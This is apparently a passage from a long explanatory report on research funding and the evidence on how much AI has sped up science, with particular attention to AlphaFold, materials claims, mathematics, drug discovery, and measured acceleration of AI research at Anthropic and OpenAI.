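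The two results are compatible. They differ partly because of the narrower range of scores and partly because the studies address different questions. In Fang and colleagues' figures, each extra point goes with 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant that scored 5 would average about 96 more citations than one that scored 15, roughly a third of what an average grant receives. But the standard deviation among grants with the same score is about 600 citations. Panels are therefore nearly useless for predicting what a particular grant will achieve, although funding the better-scoring grants still raises the average across thousands of them.

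The 96 citations probably overstate the value of the scores. Papers have attracted more citations over time while the NIH has become more selective, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha's comparisons within the same panel and year avoid this problem. They imply that funding the best-scored half of the top 20 percent, instead of picking at random from that group, would yield 8 to 11 percent more citations per grant. The lower figure counts only what the panels' scores predict beyond the applicant's record.

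In Li and Agha's study, review panels' scores were best at distinguishing among the strongest proposals and did not help to screen out little-cited work. This looks like the opposite of Boudreau's conclusion, but Li and Agha studied only funded grants, after the panels had rejected most of the weak applications. The studies also use different measures. Boudreau relies mainly on whether reviewers agree with each other, while Li and Agha rely on the grants' later outcomes.

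Reviewers agree with each other less than the citation results might suggest. In a 1981 study, Stephen Cole and two co-authors had new reviewers score 150 NSF proposals, half of which had won funding. The old and new scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, and the new scores would have reversed the funding decision for 25 to 30 percent of the proposals. In a 2018 experiment, 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 NIH proposals and showed no measurable agreement, but the NIH eventually funded all 25 projects, so the proposals may have been similar in quality.

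### The choice and the money

Grants help science by paying for work and by selecting who gets the money. Li and Agha looked only at funded grants to isolate the effect of selection, so their results do not show how much the funding itself achieved.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) measured the effect of winning a grant by comparing NIH applicants close to the funding line. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra paper over the next five years, a rise of 7 percent. This small effect doesn't necessarily mean the money was wasted, since many unsuccessful applicants found funding elsewhere and did similar work. That problem matters less when studying whole research areas, where Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Bhaven Sampat estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to between two and three more patents by private companies.

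A scientist who narrowly misses a grant is not necessarily worse than one who narrowly wins. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) followed young researchers who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an early NIH grant. Those who missed were more likely to leave the NIH system permanently, but those who stayed went on to publish more highly cited papers than the winners. Part of this gap arose because less determined researchers left, but Wang, Jones and Wang tested that explanation and thought it could not account for all of it.

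### Funding people for longer

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, funds scientists rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, usually renewed the first appointment, and tolerated early failure. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed in 1993–95 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly relied on NIH grants. They weighted the prize winners so that their earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes group.

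After appointment, Hughes investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers among the most-cited 1 percent. They also published about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. They moved into new topics more often as well, which fits the idea that secure funding encourages people to take risks.

Long funding alone probably didn't cause the 96 percent difference. If it had, the gain would be one of the largest from any method in this history. Hughes picks people it expects to do exceptional work soon, and its judges may notice promise that a count of past papers misses. An appointment also brings prestige and a generous budget, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from the effect of longer funding.

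Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tested the effect of grant length by offering American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen terms. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on others. Overall, the effects on research strategy were small. The academics may act differently with real grants, but this is the only one of these studies that varied length while holding everything else fixed.

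Averaging reviewers' scores may also discourage risk. The NIH ranks applications by average score, so a proposal that everyone quite likes can beat one that some reviewers love and others dislike. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked successful biomedical scientists to rank real project summaries with made-up panel scores. The scientists preferred proposals that divided the panel, and would accept an average score 0.1 points worse in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance. For example, on the NIH's nine-point scale, they preferred a project with half 2s and half 4s, which has a variance of 1, to one with straight 3s.

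Carson and colleagues calculated that about 10 percent of funding decisions would change based on the preferences of scientists who worked close to the topic, and 5 percent based on those of the full sample. Nobody knows whether the resulting science would be better, because the study recorded which projects scientists would choose, not what the projects discovered. The scientists also cut the divisive projects first when their budgets shrank, so part of the NIH's caution may come from having too little money for all the good proposals.

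### Lotteries and review by rivals

Fang and colleagues suggest that panels should pick out the best 20 percent of grant applications and then draw lots among them. *Research Funding* sets out the case at greater length. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants, 63 percent supported this lottery and 25 percent opposed it. Only 40 percent supported using lotteries for other kinds of grant, and past winners were more in favour than losers. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among applications that its panels can't choose between, and the British Academy has tried drawing lots among applications that its assessors judged good enough.

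These lottery schemes provide evidence about fairness and acceptance, but not yet much about discovery. Based on Li and Agha's figures, a lottery within the top group would reduce citations by 8 to 11 percent, so it would need an offsetting benefit. The obvious one is that scientists might spend less time polishing proposals, but most of the New Zealand applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on theirs.

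Another reform saves panels time by having applicants review each other's proposals. The European Southern Observatory, which runs large telescopes in Chile, tested this when allocating observing time. Each participating applicant scored a few rival proposals, and statistically their rankings agreed with the panel's as well as conventional panels agree with each other. The observatory later adopted the system for its smaller requests. An applicant could gain by marking down a rival, but one dishonest score makes little difference when each proposal has many reviewers and each reviewer scores few proposals. The system is attractive mainly because it gets a comparable ranking from people who already know the subject and want telescope time. The test does not show that either method picks the best astronomy.

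### The cost in researchers' time

Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and Nicholas Graves (2013) surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical funder and estimated that writing one year's 3,727 proposals took 550 working years, or 34 working days per proposal. About a fifth succeeded, so applicants spent about 170 days writing proposals for each grant awarded. If a scientist's time costs $800 a day, those days cost $136,000, or 8 percent of the $1.7 million figure that Jacob and Lefgren give for an NIH grant.

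This is nearly the same as the gain from ranking, which suggests that a more elaborate competition would be hard to justify. That doesn't mean the NIH should scrap the present one, because applicants may learn from writing a plan, and some competition is necessary to weed out the bottom half, where panels are more reliable. A funder could also lower the cost by asking for shorter applications, as the NIH did when it cut them from 25 pages to 12.

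Journal review takes more time in total but a smaller share of each scientist's time. Balazs Aczel, Barnabas Szaszi and Alex Holcombe (2021) estimated that referees spent over 100 million hours reviewing for journals in 2020. At 1,700 hours a year, that is the work of about 59,000 full-time people, or 0.7 percent of the world's roughly nine million full-time researchers. A minority of scientists do much of the reviewing, and the load is rising with the number of papers, including AI-assisted ones.

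Delay may be the larger drawback. If review delayed every result by six months and nobody could read it in the meantime, technology would always be six months behind where it could have been, or about 0.7 percent lower at a growth rate of 1.4 percent a year. Free early copies of papers, called preprints, have removed much of this delay in fields such as physics and machine learning.

### From citations to growth

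All of these studies measure papers, citations, patents or agreement between reviewers. Citations reflect how useful other scientists find a piece of work, which is only loosely connected to output per worker. As a rough estimate, if better selection made all research 10 percent more productive, about what ranking adds to citations, technology would be 2.8 percent higher after fifty years under the assumptions of the earlier worked example. That is an average of 0.05 percentage points of extra growth a year. The true effect is probably smaller, because grant panels choose only part of the world's research, and companies pay for most of the rest. An effect this small would be impossible to see in national productivity figures, which vary by much more from one decade to the next.

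An experiment could at least measure the effect on science. An agency would randomly assign similar applications to two selection methods and follow the projects for a decade or more. Grants average about 300 citations, with a standard deviation of about 600, so detecting a 10 percent difference would take roughly 6,400 grants in each group, by a rule of thumb used to plan medical trials. That is nearly three years' worth of grants at the rate in Li and Agha's data, where the NIH funded about 4,700 of this type a year. Using a measure less sensitive to outliers than the average would take fewer grants. Carson and colleagues mention a related test of funding rules that Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan are running with the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark.

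Measuring peer review's effect on growth would require a larger study. Whole fields or regions would have to use different selection methods for decades, and researchers would have to measure an outcome such as crop yields or production costs and track the discoveries that spread from one field to another. Governments have come close to this once, in farming. Huffman and Evenson, whose estimates of the return to farm research appeared earlier, also compared American states that received more of their federal research money through the Hatch Act's fixed formula with states that received more through competitive grants. The formula money had the larger effect on farm productivity. That comparison favours funding without outside review, but the states differed in many other ways. The competitive grants also began only in the late 1970s, so much of the research they funded had barely reached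 farms when the data ended in 1999.

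## How much has AI sped up science?

In 2018, Cockburn and colleagues suggested that deep learning could become a general method of invention. They expected it to help researchers in almost any field that has plenty of data and needs predictions. There was still little to measure at the time. Their count of papers and patents up to 2015 showed that scientists outside computing had begun to use the technique, but not whether they discovered more as a result.

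Researchers have since measured AI's effects on laboratory tasks, papers, discoveries and products. Papers are the easiest to count, so the evidence covers millions of them. There is much less evidence on discoveries and very little on products, and nobody has yet isolated how much AI in science has added to national productivity.

### Laboratory tasks

In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks, such as growing cells, that together modelled a longer procedure. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The full procedure was completed by 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the other group. In the AI group 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent in the other, but a gap that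 large would arise by chance about one time in seventeen if AI had no effect. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

The trial tested whether AI could help amateurs do dangerous work, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists. It also used models that are now more than a year old.

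AI companies have reported much larger gains on single steps. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that its GPT-5 model had suggested changes to a standard way of copying DNA in bacteria, and that in experiments by a start-up, Red Queen Bio, the new version produced 79 times as many successful copies from the same amount of DNA. Most projects need only a few copies, so the old procedure was already good enough for them.

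Even a step that does hold people up can limit the gain. If a step takes a share *s* of a project's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *s* at 5 percent and *k* at 79, the project goes 5 percent faster.

### Papers

Scientists took up language models quickly after ChatGPT appeared. Liang et al. (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate the share of text in 1.1 million papers that the models had written or altered. By September 2024 the share was up to 22 percent in computer science and up to 9 percent in mathematics and the *Nature* family of journals.

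Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied whether scientists who used these models wrote more. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024 and left out the core AI fields. To detect AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with that of the originals. They counted scientists as AI users from their first paper whose abstract looked AI-written, and compared the change in their output with the change among similar non-users.

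AI users' output rose by 36 percent in the archive for physics, mathematics and computing, 53 percent in biology and 60 percent in the social sciences. Researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained the least, 24 to 46 percent, while those with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43 to 89 percent. This makes sense if the models mostly save time on writing, because writing takes longer in a second language.

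But the gains look too large to come from faster writing alone. By the formula above, a scientist who publishes 60 percent more because of faster writing must have spent at least 37 percent of her working time on writing, even if AI cut that time to zero. An 89 percent gain would require at least 47 percent. The models may also have helped with coding and reading, or scientists may have split their results into more papers.

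Part of the gain probably comes from how Kusumegi and colleagues date adoption. They can identify a scientist as an AI user only from a posted paper, so the label depends on output, as it does for Hanlon's engineers. A scientist who posts more papers in a year gives the detector more chances to flag an abstract, so adoption will tend to coincide with a productive spell. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

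The extra papers also seem to be weaker in a way that referees find hard to spot. Preprints in more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI help, but less likely if they were written with it. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Complex prose is no longer a rough sign of careful work.

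*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million medical papers that found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023.

### Individual gains and narrower topics

The largest estimate of AI's benefit to scientists comes from a study of 41.3 million papers, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise research that used AI. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows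 how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. They also became research leaders 1.4 years earlier.

Much of the threefold gap in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't probably comes from existing differences between the two groups, so a scientist who starts using AI is unlikely to triple her output. The users may have had larger teams, more money or more ambition to begin with. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the same people before and after they started using AI and found gains of 24 to 89 percent, though they studied a different kind of AI.

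Hao and colleagues also found that AI use was associated with a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics and 22 percent less engagement between scientists. AI works best where there is a lot of data, and researchers who use it move towards those areas. This would lower λ in the idea production function, because more people would work on the same problems. Individual scientists could then gain much more from AI than science as a whole.

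Some evidence suggests that AI instead widens what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added an AI chat system to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, people who reached scientific papers through Bing opened books 26 percent more often, relative to people who came through Google, and read slightly newer and less-cited work. Authors in their study who used AI also cited newer papers. Scientists can read more widely and still study a narrower range of topics, though, and the two studies cover mostly different kinds of AI.

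Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared about 698,000 papers that used AI methods with 430,000 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024, adjusting for field, year and team size. AI papers were 16 percentage points more likely to be among the most novel tenth, measured by how rarely other papers cite the same combination of journals. They were also about 9 points more likely to be among the most-cited tenth after three years.

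The novelty result may be largely automatic, as Ding and colleagues say. A biologist who applies an image-recognition program to cells has to cite an unusual combination of computing and biology journals, whatever she finds. A second measure, whether a paper introduces a phrase that later papers reuse, is harder to satisfy just by combining fields. On it, the AI papers led by only 5 points, and before the adjustments they were slightly behind, at 20.6 percent against 22.4. Papers that applied an existing AI tool did worst. Those that modified an AI model for a problem in their own field did best, which suggests that the scientists who gained most had also put the most work into the tool.

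### AlphaFold

AlphaFold offers a better test, because it does one clearly defined job, predicting the shapes of proteins, and arrived suddenly. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists find these shapes by experiment, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. Solving a single structure takes months or years and often costs $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Biologists have solved about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s.

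AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network trained on structures biologists had already solved uses this evidence to predict the position of every atom. It repeats the calculation several times to refine the result and gives each part a confidence score from 0 to 100.

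In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about a ten-billionth of a metre. The next best program's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind released the software and the first predictions in July 2021, and the free database has since grown to more than 200 million structures, about 1,500 times as many as biologists had solved by experiment in fifty years.

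Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared scientists who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists, in a study that Google DeepMind funded.

| Outcome | Difference for work that built on AlphaFold |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | +45 to 49% |
| Papers per researcher | +2.5% |
| Papers per laboratory | +5.1%, only marginally significant |
| Citations per paper | +29% |
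| Chance that a patent cites the work | +23 to 34% |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the paper | about double |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the researcher's work | no detectable difference |

Other recent advances in structural biology, some of which did not use AI, were associated with similar gains in papers, citations and patents, so AlphaFold looks like one of several good new research tools. The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls AlphaFold's effect on applied work "moderate and mixed". Google DeepMind (2025) gave a more favorable account, in which users submitted over 40 percent more "novel" structures. In the study, that figure covers all experimental structures, and novelty is a separate result.

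Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count anyone who has cited AlphaFold as a user, and they can't rule out that the most active laboratories adopted it first. Hill and Stein found that the total number of experimental structures barely changed after 2021. These results can both be right. By 2024 about a fifth of new structures came from papers that cited AlphaFold. If AlphaFold caused its users to submit 47 percent more structures than they otherwise would have, the total would be only about 7 percent higher, which is easy to miss in a count that varies from year to year.

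### Which proteins biologists study

AlphaFold did not stop experimenters from starting new projects and publishing them in leading journals. Its predictions are not perfect substitutes for experiments. In one careful comparison, about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. The program also usually gives a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached. Some experimenters may also prefer the work they trained for.

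Experimenters instead used the predictions to speed up their own work. The X-ray method produces a pattern from which the biologist has to work out the protein's structure, and this is much easier if she can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before 2021, she could do so only if somebody had already solved one. Hill and Stein found that the share of structures solved this way was about 40 percentage points lower for unfamiliar proteins than for those with a known relative. A few years after AlphaFold, the gap was under 10 points, and AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the unfamiliar proteins solved this way.

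Hill and Stein compared research on proteins that already had an experimental structure in 2021, about 8 percent of well-documented proteins, with research on the rest. AlphaFold's predictions added little for the first group but provided new information about the second. The number of papers on each group had grown at similar rates from 2017 to 2020. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, but its method is the strongest in this literature.

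The result concerns the direction of research more than its speed. The comparison would look the same if biologists had written no more papers in total but had shifted some of their work from solved proteins to unsolved ones. That shift may still be valuable, because biologists had long concentrated on a few well-known proteins.

In the preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found a similar change among experimenters. The share of projects on new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend implied. Papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no such break. But biologists with an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to use AlphaFold, so some of them might have chosen the same protein anyway. The old trend also may not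 have continued, since no share can fall by 1.2 points a year forever.

Hao and colleagues found that AI in general narrowed research, but AlphaFold widened it. Sun and colleagues offer an explanation based on the ratio of a project's chance of success with AI to its chance without it. Suppose AI raises the chance from 80 to 90 percent for a familiar protein and from 20 to 40 percent for an unfamiliar one. The first project becomes about 1.1 times as likely to succeed and the second twice as likely, so some scientists will switch to the second. If a tool gives its largest relative gains on familiar problems, some will switch to those instead. Most AI tools may well have this effect because they learn from existing data. AlphaFold could do better on unfamiliar proteins partly because the same physics governs how all proteins fold.

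### Materials

For a few months, economists seemed to have direct evidence that AI speeds up discovery inside a company. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, released in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a large American firm that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to 1,018 scientists in randomly ordered waves. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and product innovation supposedly rose 17 percent. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper.

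In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked the preprint archive to remove the paper. None of the paper's numbers should count as evidence. This is a loss because no other study here uses a randomised comparison to follow one tool from discovery to products, as the paper claimed to do.

Claims about the number of new materials AI has found are also disputed. In November 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the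 listed structures were small variations on known materials.

At the same time as GNoME, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and several co-authors re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials were new. The computer had predicted crystals in which, for example, two metals occupy separate, regular positions. In many real samples, the metals are scattered at random over the same positions, a disordered version that chemists already knew. The two versions look alike in an X-ray measurement, so the software that analysed the samples could easily confuse them. This problem probably affected about two thirds of the claimed successes.

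In Evenson and Kislev's terms, GNoME produced an enormous number of draws with little effort per draw. The draws help only if researchers can tell which ones are good, and in materials science this still means making and testing the compounds. Biologists had solved enough protein structures to train AlphaFold and test it on structures it had not seen. Materials scientists have large databases of calculated energies, but far less data on how to make a compound or what it is good for.

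### Mathematics

Mathematicians can check some AI results much more easily. If a person or program writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid. The check doesn't show whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, or whether somebody had already proved it.

These gaps have caused confusion about the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The model had instead found solutions that were already published, which was still useful. Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation", since "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

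In early 2026, Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported running an AI system on 700 of the problems that Bloom listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its answers and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were valid only under an interpretation that made the problem trivial. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, but eight of those solutions were already in the literature, which left five apparently new results from 700 attempts. Feng and colleagues suspected that the solved problems had stayed open because few people had tried them.

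Some results are easy for anyone to verify. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and keep the ones that score best, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. Every problem had to have a score that a computer could calculate, which excludes most of mathematics.

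AI systems have improved much since these tests. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5 percent in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Solving these problems is different from finding a new result that other people need, but the improvement is so large that the success rate from early 2026 is probably out of date.

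On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to read them. The Lean proofs are good evidence that the formal statements are true, but it will take longer to find out how many of the results are new and whether other mathematicians build on them. The number of manuscripts, like the number of papers, is a weak measure of scientific progress, especially when a computer can produce hundreds.

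### Medicines

Faster science should lead most directly to products in drug discovery. In 2020, a group at MIT used AI to search for antibiotics. They tested 2,335 molecules on bacteria, trained a neural network on the results and used it to rank more than 107 million others. Of the 23 top candidates that they then tested, eight (35 percent) killed bacteria or slowed their growth, compared with about 5 percent of the original set. Here the AI both made trials cheaper and gave the laboratory better candidates to test.

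AlphaFold's effect on drug development is much less clear. Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether a candidate molecule binds to a protein, an early step in developing most drugs. Through 2024 they found no increase for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted, though the estimate is very imprecise and companies keep many such experiments secret. A shortage of targets probably doesn't explain the lack of an increase, since approved drugs target only about 15 percent of the perhaps 4,500 human proteins that drugs could act on. Before a company invests in a new target, it needs evidence that the protein matters in a disease. Biologists get this evidence from years of work on cells and animals, and AlphaFold seems to have encouraged some of that work.

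Madura Jayatunga and co-authors (2024) counted how often molecules that AI had helped to discover succeeded in clinical trials. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65 percent. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about the usual rate. With only ten results, the true second-phase rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

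If the first-phase advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, the chance that a drug entering trials wins approval would rise from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. A doubling would be a large one-off gain, but it would reverse only one of the about six halvings in new drugs per research dollar that Scannell and his co-authors found between 1950 and 2010. The companies in the sample may also have chosen well-understood targets, which would make success more likely with or without AI.

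One of the most advanced of these drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result was promising, but the trial was far too small and short to show whether the drug keeps people alive. A larger trial takes years, and AI has so far done little to shorten the time patients must take a drug before doctors know whether it works.

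Slow steps like this one still make any effect on national productivity hard to see. Castellacci and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP by 0.66 percent over a decade. He calculated it from the share of tasks across the economy that AI can do and the likely saving on each. The forecast covers ordinary work and leaves out what faster science would add.

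## How much has AI sped up AI research?

AI research has fewer slow steps than drug development because most of it happens on computers. It is also the field where developers use each better AI system to build the next one. If AI has become a compounding method of invention anywhere, the effect should appear first in the labs that develop it.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how many times more productive people are with AI than without it. Its size depends on what counts as output. Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of her time writing code, and AI makes her code five times as fast. If she keeps the same mix of work, she finishes about 1.5 times as much research. If she keeps coding for the same number of hours, she writes five times as much code but plans experiments and interprets results no faster. Her laboratory may gain less than she does, because its experiments also need computer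 chips.

### Timing programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and for each task METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

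Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown doesn't describe current ones. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates.

When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new recruits. Neither result rules out zero effect. The true gain was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI. The gain from hybrid corn was similarly hard to measure in Griliches's corn belt once nearly every farmer had switched.

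METR (2026) surveyed technical workers on how much AI had raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. The Decoder notes that Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the productivity gain, and that the median estimate from 130 of its staff was a fourfold gain.

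METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that the eightfold increase in code still implies an uplift of more than two. One standard formula estimates uplift by raising 8 to the power of coding's share of the work, which gives 2.8 if coding was half the work and 2 if it was a third. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

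In a reply to Kwa's note, one reader described testing many more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before. Evenson and Kislev's search model would predict something similar, because each doubling of trials adds about the same improvement, so eight times as many trials add only three times what one doubling adds. Checking the code also takes time, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic.

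### What the laboratories report

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic made these ratings itself, using its own models. If the work Claude leads took no human time, the same people could finish about 1.35 times as much work in total, and any help with the other tasks would add to that. But people still supervise that work, and the futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic recorded no tasks that AI completed entirely by itself.

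On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. By OpenAI's count, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

Naam cites less impressive results from the same OpenAI report. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 percent of the time. The longest tasks they could do alone 80 percent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have predicted about four hours for OpenAI's best model at the time. Naam acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from those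 in the report, but a sixteenfold gap is hard to explain by that difference alone.

His data end in July, though, and OpenAI's researchers began to use AI much more in August. A chart from the company's report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows the median researcher's AI use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the researchers had gained access to GPT-6 Astra. The chart measures how much computing the researchers used, so it doesn't show whether they made more discoveries.

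### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The most direct test is whether new models now improve faster. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company must judge whether it makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself to meet the threshold.

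In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up AI research by less than a factor of two. In September, it gave a figure of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling. In the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, it gave a figure of 1.7.

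METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier ones because METR included three models that Anthropic had not released.

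METR's overall range is 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. So Anthropic may have sped up more than the industry as a whole. The index also favours tasks with easily checked answers, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

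METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists a hiring spree, new data and a research breakthrough as other possible causes. Any of these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

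Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

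Staff estimates were much higher than the measured pace. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and question wording of a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report.

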